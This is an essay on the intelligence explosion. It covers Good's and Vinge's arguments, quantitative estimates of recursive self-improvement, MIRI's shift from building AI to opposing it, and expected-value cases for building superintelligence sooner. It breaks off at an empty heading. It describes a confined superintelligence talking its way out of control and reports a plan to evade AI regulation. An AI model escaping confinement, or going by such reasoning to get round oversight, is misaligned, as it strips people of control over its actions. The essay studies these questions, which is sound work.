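# Belief in an intelligence explosion as a reason to build AI and as a reason to oppose building it

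## The belief in an intelligence explosion and the two conclusions drawn from it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence that begins when AI systems can design better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1959 and named it in 1965. For decades it interested mainly a few mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. Today the companies that train the most capable AI models, often called frontier labs, are openly trying to automate their own research, the step that would start such an explosion.

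Some people who expect an intelligence explosion have concluded that they should help build AI, and have gone to work on it or have founded and funded companies to do so. Others, often from the same circles, have concluded that this work should stop. The two groups share much of their reasoning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues that an explosion may come soon and could cause humanity to lose control over its machines. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, both frontier labs, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who have warned publicly about where it is heading.

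Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion would lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence, and a "hard takeoff" is an explosion so fast that people have no time to respond while it happens. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever the reason for doing it. Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Friendly AI is an older name for part of it.

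### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In a 1951 text, Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers and eventually take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this text in a timeline of early ideas on the subject. Good added a mechanism. He wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and from then on machines will handle all the problems of science and technology.

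The version that everyone quotes came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with a flat assertion: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The argument for the explosion then goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
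2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same again. Intelligence "explodes" and leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

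The filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often drop the condition at the end. The condition matters a lot because Good thought people would need the machine to tell them how to control it.

The argument starts from a machine already far above the human level, so one can ask why anybody would build one. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This was a guess, as was his view that the ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

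The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too quickly and that each round of improvement not take too long, and the five steps guarantee neither. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better, the next gain is 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first.

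### Vinge and the singularitarians

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its more famous name, "the Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, used the term for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the break in history that would follow. John von Neumann had earlier used the word for the accelerating pace of technology in general, but Vinge saw superhuman minds as the essence of the Singularity.

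Vinge argued mostly by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would be about as far ahead of humans as humans are of animals, and could create even more intelligent minds in less time. Vinge listed four possible routes to such minds: computers that "wake up", large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier route than pure AI, and would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

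Vinge was much more pessimistic than Good about control. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought confinement would fail too, because a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly could, over years, come up with "helpful advice" that happens to open the door. Rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less able, so competition would favour machines without them. Laws against building it would only ensure that "someone else will get them first". Vinge counted the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results.

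Even so, Vinge stressed that people are "the initiators" and have some freedom to choose the starting conditions. It may not be clear which nudge is the right one, though, as with an avalanche.

The meaning of "singularitarian" shifted in a similar way, from prediction to action. Mark Plus, a writer among the Extropians (a circle of technological optimists who wanted to extend human life and abilities), coined the word in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. Within a decade it had come to mean someone who works to bring the singularity about in a good form, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* of 2000 did much to establish that usage. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word a milder definition, as a person who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. Most people who hold the belief today do not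 use the label. The activist meaning includes a recommendation to help bring the singularity about, which does not follow from believing in it.

### Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out

Researchers have recently tried to quantify the step that Good left open. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and the larger workforce builds still better systems. The paper concentrates on software because a lab can use an improved model almost at once, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. If AI systems reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, the chips of a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

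Whether the loop accelerates depends largely on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI, explain it simply. Double the research effort. If the efficiency of AI software doubles too, r is 1. If it quadruples, r is 2. Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the output of one round becomes the workforce of the next:

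- With r below 1, each doubling of effort buys less than a doubling of the workforce. Every round falls a little further short and progress slows down.
- With r at exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate.
- With r above 1, each doubling more than pays for the next one, and progress accelerates for as long as r stays there.

In symbols, let A be the quality of the software and E the research labour. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

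dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour helps. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β. The value of r is λ divided by β.

The central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, from Ho and Whitfill, lie between 1.2 and 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Taken at face value, the averages for the three fields imply that each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 3.4 and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, or roughly a year and a half, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

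Ho and Whitfill have limited trust in these estimates. They used the number of published papers in a field as a stand-in for research effort, which misses ideas from neighboring fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, relies on a technique inspired by work in computer vision. The 90 percent intervals are also wide. Those for computer vision and reinforcement learning run from well below 1 to above 2, while the lower end for language models is 1.07.

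Computing power is a bigger worry, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments. An explosion driven by software alone would leave the supply of chips roughly fixed while the number of researchers grew rapidly. Ho and Whitfill estimate that a 1 percent rise in computing power adds about two-thirds of a percent to effective research effort. On a simple model in which additional labour can partly make up for missing chips, this cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value, which puts them all below 1. So the figures of 1.2 to 1.9 support an explosion only if automated researchers can get round the shortage, for instance by learning from small experiments what will work at full scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, but nobody knows whether those extrapolations will hold as the largest models keep growing.

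Chan and colleagues list four frictions. Two are diminishing returns and limits on computing power and data. Data is a problem mainly where answers are hard to check, since models can practise on problems in mathematics and coding and learn from whether they succeed. The third is that some tasks resist automation. Modelling suggests that fast enough automation elsewhere could overcome this, although there are no data on which tasks will resist automation. The fourth is that some work simply takes time. Training a large model, for example, can take three months or more.

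The time each round of the loop takes limits how explosive growth can be. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that progress can head towards infinity at a definite date, as it does in some models, only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. If that time is fixed, growth can still be faster than exponential. The infinities don't trouble Ord, and probably nobody in the field takes them literally. A model that holds only for a short period may still cover an enormous range of capabilities.

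The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), splits r in two. In models with a single r, enough mediocre researchers can equal one brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the man who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency (how much research a given amount of computing power yields on tasks AI can already do) from capability (what share of research tasks AI can do at all). Each has its own r, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The central estimate for capability is 3.45, well above 1. For efficiency it is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated draws of the uncertain inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading that share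 as a probability. The model also leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments, which seems to bias the result somewhat toward an explosion.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on unsupported assumptions about growth. The paper addresses a strong version of the claim, in which the intelligence of self-improving machines keeps accelerating until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. Its central objection is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. To sustain Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry had to make up for an eighteen-fold fall in research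 productivity. Machines doing the research would face the same problem, and even a modest decline in productivity, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, would slow growth substantially.

All of this can be true and r can still be above 1. The equation already includes the difficulty of finding ideas, as β, and r depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to more than make up for it. Moore's law is an awkward example for Thorstad. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings of chip capacity, while an eighteen-fold rise in effort is a little over four. Measured the way r is, that is a return of about 5. The effort here includes spending on equipment as well as people, so the figure for labour alone would be lower, and chips cannot quickly redesign themselves. Still, a field can have steeply diminishing returns and yield far more than it would need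 to keep such a loop going.

Thorstad also objects that more transistors have not meant proportionally more intelligence, and this objection holds up better. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance. Estimates of r mostly measure software efficiency, and a hundredfold gain in efficiency is not obviously a hundredfold gain in intelligence. Even the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate requires r to stay constant while software quality improves more than 350-fold. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1, as AI runs into computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

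Thorstad also held that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. The second claim is harder to defend in late 2026. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August of this year. According to Chan and colleagues, the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to start an explosion, but are probably getting close. Given this evidence, the weaker claim that years of AI progress could shrink into months is a real possibility. The evidence gives much less support to the claim Thorstad attacked, that the acceleration will continue until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people.

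### What the belief leaves open

Believing that an intelligence explosion is coming does not by itself imply that anyone should build AGI or that anyone should prevent it. Good wrote in 1959 that the result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled matters, and that it would be important to give them the aim of serving human beings. Later believers differed over which of these outcomes they emphasized. Kurzweil expected an end to ageing, hunger and pollution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same premise about rapid growth to argue that superintelligence poses an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

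Belief in an intelligence explosion cannot by itself settle whether to build AI. Let p be the chance that things go well, G the value of a good outcome and L the loss from a bad one. The expected value of building AI is then pG − (1−p)L. If an explosion would make both G and L a thousand times larger, the expected value also becomes a thousand times larger but keeps its sign. Suppose G and L are equal, and one person puts p at 95 percent while another puts it at 5 percent. Both will agree that this is the most important decision in history, but the first will favor building AI and the second will oppose it.

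So the decision whether to build AI depends on three further judgements. One is how likely a good outcome is, which depends mostly on whether people could control the machine. I. J. Good hoped it would be docile enough to explain how to control it, while Vinge thought that neither confinement nor rules would work.

The decision also depends on how much harm a delay would do. Suppose a delay would raise the chance of a good outcome from p to q, and nobody else builds in the meantime. If G is the gain from a good outcome and L is the loss from a bad one, waiting is worthwhile when (q − p)(G + L) is greater than the harm from the delay. That harm might be small, or it might be most of what is at stake. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had lived through one world war and was writing in the middle of the Cold War, thought that humanity might not survive without an ultraintelligent machine.

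The remaining judgement is about who will build it if you do not. Good eventually changed his mind on this point. In 1998 he wrote a short autobiographical note, in the third person, for an award from a computing society, and Barrat later found a copy among papers that a friend had kept. Good now suspected that "survival" in his famous first sentence should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. "He thinks we are lemmings," he wrote. Vinge had started from the same competition and concluded that people should at least try to choose the starting conditions. A believer today can also conclude from it that the most careful builders should get there first, or that a halt will only work if it binds every rival at once.

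## How the Singularity Institute went from building AI to warning against it

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in 2000, aiming to build a superintelligence soon. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and it now campaigns for a worldwide halt to such work. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote most of its early theory, has expected an intelligence explosion throughout. But he changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do if its makers took no special care over its goals.

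Much of the story comes from blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 to show how a clever person can stay wrong for years. He wrote from memory and had a lesson to teach, so the posts need checking. Several documents from 2000 and 2001 survive, and they mostly support his account.

### Why a teenager wanted the singularity sooner

Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, the year he turned 17. He writes in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that he knew at once he would spend the rest of his life creating one. At eleven he had planned to work on nanotechnology, meaning machinery built molecule by molecule. He now thought intelligence was the better cause, since a smarter mind could invent nanotechnology and much else. He also thought it unfair that some people are born with more intelligence than others, and he wanted everyone, including himself, to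 have more of it.

Yudkowsky's upbringing gave him little reason to be cautious about technology. His father used to say that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, Jerry Pournelle's reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources. In *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he says these influences led him to see history as a conflict between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination and anaesthetics in childbirth. Anyone who remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits sounded to him like someone trying to regulate it out of existence. The Extropians, on whose mailing list he published his ideas, were no more cautious and strongly distrusted authority.

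When people pointed out to Yudkowsky that intelligence and goodness are different things, he thought they were in denial. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and nobody can explain the finer points of cooperation to a chimpanzee, so he assumed that a superintelligence would be supremely moral.

By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It went roughly like this:

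1. Either life has a meaning, or no outcome is better than any other.
2. If no outcome is better than any other, it makes no difference what anyone does. That case drops out of any calculation of expected value, and people can act as though life has a meaning.
3. Humans are still arguing about what the meaning is, so the problem is probably too hard for them.
4. A superintelligence could solve it.
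5. So building a superintelligence is the right thing to do, if anything is.

Yudkowsky had a reply to the objection that the machine might wipe out humanity. He argued that either this would be the right thing to do, or there is no right thing to do, in which case the objection has no force.

The arithmetic in step 2 is fine. If every action has a value of zero, that case adds zero to the total, however probable it is. The problem lies between steps 4 and 5, where the argument assumes that the machine will act on what it discovers. It might discover what is good for people and still not pursue it. Human extinction would then be a real loss. If the probability of that case is c and the loss is L, it lowers the value of building the machine by cL, which does not cancel out. Yudkowsky gave much the same diagnosis in 2008. He had assumed, without noticing, that an argument able to compel any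 mind is the same thing as what humans mean by "right".

In 1997 or 1998, Yudkowsky did begin to take a different danger seriously, that of nanotechnological weapons. Other enthusiasts were saying that defence against them would be easy, and some talked of unassailable walls of diamond. Yudkowsky observed that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. During the argument he noticed, for the first time, that the survival of all intelligent life on Earth was at risk. He concluded that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, which meant working on it at full speed, as he already planned to do.

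### The plan of January 2000

Yudkowsky announced his plan to the Extropian list on 1 January 2000, in a post titled *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*. The target date was 2010.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) was a set of instructions, and Yudkowsky stressed that it was not a forecast. It defined success as the existence of at least one mind beyond the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. Yudkowsky preferred a target date of 2005 to one of 2010. He based both dates on his guess about when more destructive technologies would be ready, and did not claim that AI was most likely to arrive on either date.

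The plan centred on a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human at first but able to redesign itself repeatedly, each time using the intelligence it had gained. I. J. Good's argument had started from a machine already far above the human level, and a seed AI was supposed to reach that level.

Yudkowsky thought that no single project with a realistic budget could write such a program. He wanted to spread the work around:

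- Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may use and improve. The free operating system Linux was one of the models.
- Companies would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write and repair. Yudkowsky put information technology at half of all capital spending in the United States, so the savings could pay for an industry.
- The industry would bring in more volunteers, more private research and more computing power. Since the AI's speciality would be source code, each improvement would also bring it closer to understanding its own.
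- A nonprofit institute would pay for the first prototype and for the final project, which would probably run on rented supercomputers.

Yudkowsky considered Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI. Douglas Lenat's program had done well at tasks from games to circuit design, and Yudkowsky thought matching it would be enough for the first stages. Much of the rest existed only in his notes. He admitted this was true of Flare, the new programming language that the later stages needed, and called his own discussion of it "aggravated vaporware".

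The commercial idea has proved more accurate than the timetable. Frontier labs now sell AI that writes software and use it to speed up their own research. But their systems learn from vast amounts of data, whereas Yudkowsky expected to need a huge amount of original coding and design.

He also gave advice on opponents. He knew of no group that directly opposed the project's immediate aims, and he wanted to keep it that way. He wrote that the easiest path required rich believers in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in seed AI, no interference from politicians, and "citadels of technophobia worrying about something else". He doubted that this could last, because he thought the idea was too powerful to stay within a small circle.

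If governments tried to regulate AI, he said, the project should fight the rules and evade any that passed. It should keep copies of its work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He thought a complete ban was unlikely in the United States unless the singularity became a major public issue, but he said the project should be able to respond to one by becoming an anonymous network whose members submitted encrypted code. He expected opponents to accuse the project of plotting the end of humanity, whatever it said.

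Yudkowsky argued against slowing nanotechnology down, despite its dangers, in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which he published on the same day as the plan and revised in April 2001. He thought a ban in the democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. He also thought that regulation spreads, so a law on nanotechnology would make a law on AI easier to pass. He feared that each enthusiast would try to suppress the technology another was counting on, as some people already argued that nanotechnology was the key to the future and that AI would exterminate humanity. And he did not trust himself, or anyone else, to know which technologies the future would need.

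Yudkowsky opposed delaying AI because he thought someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also argued that delay would condemn many living people to die of old age. He counted 150,000 deaths a day (about 55 million a year) and mentioned that all four of his grandparents were alive. He wrote that even if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating one might still be a goal everyone could share, because dying in the creation of something better was less pointless than dying in a war.

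The case for speed depends heavily on the belief that a superintelligence will be good. If the chance of a good outcome is close to 100 percent, waiting can raise it only slightly, while people keep dying and the weapons get closer to being built. So anyone who shared the view of superintelligence that Yudkowsky held in 2000 had good reason to hurry.

### The institute and its first donor

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins), according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Brian Atkins provided its initial funding. The institute stated its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". American charities file those forms after the year they cover, so the word "Friendly" may date from slightly after the founding.

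Within weeks Yudkowsky marked large parts of his plan as obsolete. The institute might not need an AI industry after all, and it now intended to have a private research team write the seed AI in three stages instead of working in the open. His main explanation for this first big revision was that he understood seed AI better, and that building one might take fewer resources than he had thought. He did not give danger as a reason for dropping open source.

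In its early years, the institute produced very little software, and what it built did almost nothing to bring the singularity closer. It formally started work on Flare in July 2001 and cancelled the project in 2003.

### How the premise fell

In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls a first doubt that looked trivial. In 2000, he wondered whether some people would want an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. By his own logic this did not matter, since in a meaningless world nothing is right and there is no particular reason to respect anyone's wishes. But these people would have a reason to support a rival project that respected their wishes, and Yudkowsky hated the idea of people fighting over the singularity.

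Yudkowsky also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would probably prefer not to die, whatever the meaning of life. He felt that someone who helps a project out of altruism should never come to regret it. So he began to look for a fallback morality that programmers could write into the machine in case it did not find one by pure logic. He still thought he would probably not need it. Whatever his motive, he says, what mattered was that he had to think in technical detail for the first time about how to put a morality into a machine. Working through the details gradually made morality less mysterious to him.

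The result was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length work that the institute launched in June 2001. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, including AI that has improved itself far beyond the human level. He argued that a design could not rely on the machine being stupid or believing something false, since such tricks would fail in the long run, and that designers should not assume they could restrain it by force. He wrote that both success and failure could have arbitrarily large consequences, and that the future of humanity was at stake.

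This sounds like the later Yudkowsky, but he kept some of his old confidence. He considered a story in which people ask an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and it turns the whole solar system into computers to do so. He replied that everyone who hears the story can tell that the AI has behaved badly. If designers could build an AI that fully understood what those listeners understand, they might not have to compromise on the design. That holds only if the AI also cares about what it understands, and much of the work is about designing goals to make it care. But Yudkowsky still saw such designs as something to do "just to be sure". He was not yet sure that a superintelligence could really pursue a worthless goal.

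He reached this view through trying to write a science-fiction story. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the plot involved a physical effect that reached back through time. If the effect made an event certain, it also made the earlier events leading to it certain. The effect had no mind or goals, yet it produced a chosen result. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which shaped human brains without foresight. The effect in the story gave him a third example, which helped him see what all three had in common. Each narrows the future to a small part of what is possible, and he called any process that does this an optimisation process.

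On this view, the two main parts of an intelligent machine are a model of the world, which links possible actions to their results, and a utility function, which ranks those results. The machine takes the action that, according to the model, will lead to the highest-ranked result. The model doesn't determine the ranking, so if a programmer replaces the ranking with a different one, the same machine will pursue a different result just as skilfully. Improving the model makes the machine better at achieving its goal but doesn't change the goal.

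Yudkowsky now looked back at the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that, as far as the design made sense at all, it would have wiped out the human race. It would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

The insight refutes the claim that any sufficiently intelligent mind must be good, but it doesn't show that the machines people build will be bad. A commenter called Roko objected at the time that not every mind is an optimiser of this kind, and Yudkowsky agreed that humans aren't. He needed a further premise to get from "an AI could have any goal" to "an AI will probably kill us": that good goals are such a small fraction of the possible ones that nobody will find them by luck. He believed this too, and it remains one of the main disputes between builders and opponents.

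*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates the full break to late 2002, when Yudkowsky decided he had to stop and say that he was not ready to write code. This was embarrassing in a field where people took you seriously if you had a program, or at least a plan to start programming once funded. He had also been telling people that careless projects would beat careful ones that paused to work on safety. He now thought this was irrelevant, because even the best candidate project could kill everyone. He wrote that the rule he should have followed all along was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

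The dates of this change are less certain than the overall account. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that he was not really sure what order the events had happened in, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. He also found his old writings too painful to reread. One reader commented that most of the change had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky remembered.

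The older documents narrow down when Yudkowsky changed his mind. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he recalled having been sure that a superintelligence would be super-ethical. He still called this "probably true", but he no longer knew whether such ethics would involve kindness as humans understand it. By December 2004, in a mailing-list reply, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he was calling his old belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake. He gave up the belief between those two dates, which fits both his own date of late 2002 and the reader's earlier one.

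The same documents support the most unflattering part of Yudkowsky's account, that he kept his conclusion long after his original reasons for it had changed. He first wanted to build AI quickly because intelligence was good, and then because nanotechnology was dangerous. When he began to suspect that AI might be dangerous too, he added a safety feature and carried on. This should make us a little suspicious of anyone, builder or opponent, who keeps changing their reasons but not their recommendation. He finally changed his recommendation once he thought that a superintelligence without the right design would be fatal. If the chance of a good outcome is close to zero now and research could raise it substantially, waiting is worth a great deal, even though 150,000 people die each day.

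### What stayed the same

Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superintelligence, though no longer right away. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, and would gladly contribute ideas if somebody found at least $100 million a year for it. But he thought nobody was paying enough attention for that to happen, and computers kept getting faster, so the institute stayed with AI. In April 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. That hope probably led to the long series of blog posts on which he later founded LessWrong. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised his account of the objective that a Friendly AI should have, which suggests that the institute still expected somebody to build one.

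He did not favor regulation either. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) has a minus sign beside regulation in its table of contents and another beside relinquishment, the deliberate giving up of a technology. Only "selective support" gets a plus. The paper came before the full break, but the institute's later official purpose suggests that it still preferred to build AI itself. From 2007 to 2009, that purpose was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and to foster a community of AGI researchers.

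In 2008, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, questioned this strategy in a comment on Yudkowsky's post about his folly. He described the strategy as solving Friendly AI first and only then building a powerful AGI. Legg doubted that anyone could solve Friendly AI without a concrete AGI design to work on. He also expected that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so he thought Yudkowsky was unlikely to be first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know that the place is good.

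Both points can be true. If making an AI safe takes longer than building one, a careful project will lose the race, and if an unsafe AI is fatal, winning with one is no better. The remaining option for an institute like this one is to persuade everyone else to wait. Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion in the post, but someone with his beliefs could easily reach it.

The institute was funding somebody else's AGI project at the time. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had written a glowing blurb for *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, became the institute's director of research in 2007. The next year the institute gave a grant that helped found OpenCog, his open-source project to build AGI. The project also started with a large body of code and designs that Goertzel's company Novamente had developed since 2001. Google's summer programme for student programmers paid for eleven interns. All this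 comes from Timelines, a secondary source.

The grant is hard to reconcile with a rule against proceeding until it is safe to do so. Part of the explanation may be that Yudkowsky did not run the institute. Tyler Emerson was its executive director from 2004. He brought in the investor Peter Thiel as a donor, and under him the institute began the annual conferences through which DeepMind later found an early backer. After Emerson left in early 2009, the institute gave OpenCog less weight. Goertzel stepped down in 2010 and later publicly criticized the institute's warnings. The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenCog owed more to Emerson and Goertzel than to Yudkowsky.

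In 2010 the institute rewrote its purpose again, this time to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI and to try to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology. The 2013 version, from the year the institute changed its name, listed research, public awareness and advice first. Its last item still allowed the institute to build its own smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary".

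## Arguments for building superintelligence sooner

Yudkowsky stopped calling for speed once he came to believe that a carelessly designed superintelligence would kill everyone. Other people still use his old reasons for hurrying, and some of them agree that the danger is real but argue that waiting has downsides too.

### What a year of delay costs

About 62 million people die each year, mostly of disease and old age. If a superintelligence could develop medicine that prevented nearly all of these deaths, building it a year sooner would save tens of millions of lives. But another year of safety research might reduce the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone.

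About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. Call this m. Let p be the chance that AGI kills everyone if people launch it now, and d the amount by which a year's delay would lower that chance. Suppose that all that matters is how many people alive today survive into a world with a safe superintelligence:

- If the launch happens now, the expected share is 1 − p.
- If it happens in a year, a share m has already died, and the expected share is (1 − m)(1 − p + d).

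Waiting is better if d is larger than about m(1 − p). When p is 20 percent, a year's delay has to lower the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. About 62 million people die during the year, but each of them had a 20 percent chance of dying in the catastrophe anyway, so the delay causes about 50 million additional deaths. Lowering the risk to 8.2 billion people by 0.6 percentage points saves about as many lives on average.

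A figure of 20 percent is not unusual among prominent people in the field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, quotes 20 percent from Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both were talking about catastrophe in a loose sense, which need not mean that everyone dies. Across Amodei's range the threshold hardly moves, from 0.68 points to 0.56. What changes a great deal with p is how much of the risk a year of work has to remove:

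| Risk if launched now | Fall needed to justify a year's delay | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 points | 74% |
| 5% | 0.71 points | 14% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.75% |
| 95% | 0.04 points | 0.04% |

Two people can agree about medicine and the pace of safety research but still disagree about whether to wait. If a year of research removes a tenth of the risk, someone who puts the initial risk at 5 percent should launch now, but not someone who puts it at 20 percent.

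The rule is crude because it assumes that superintelligence would end nearly all death and treats all survivors alike. Most of those who would die during the wait are old, while a catastrophe would kill children too. This age difference hardly matters if survivors live for a thousand years, but it matters a lot if they gain only another twenty. Ordinary medicine could lower the death rate during the wait, or a war could raise it. The rule also leaves out everyone not yet born.

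### Dangers other than AI

Waiting may also endanger humanity as a whole. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnological weapons. People who make this argument now talk more about engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which a well-behaved superintelligence could help prevent.

The same arithmetic applies if m is replaced with h, the yearly chance that something other than AGI destroys humanity. If h is 0.1 percent and p is 20 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AGI by more than 0.08 percentage points. This risk is a much weaker reason to hurry than ordinary deaths, unless h is far higher than 0.1 percent. It should persuade more people, though, because it also applies to those who care mainly about future generations, for whom extinction is the same loss whether AGI or a virus causes it.

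*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) describes a trade-off between two kinds of risk. "State" risk accumulates for as long as the world stays as it is, and "transition" risk comes all at once, when someone launches a superintelligence. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as that year's state risk would lower it. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques may lead such actors to launch sooner, so it may not always reduce existential risk.

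A weakness of the argument is that h depends partly on AI. Systems well short of superintelligence may help people make biological weapons. A pause after those systems are built would prolong that danger, whereas a pause before then would keep h lower than it would be in a race. The argument for speed is therefore stronger against a late pause than against an early one.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

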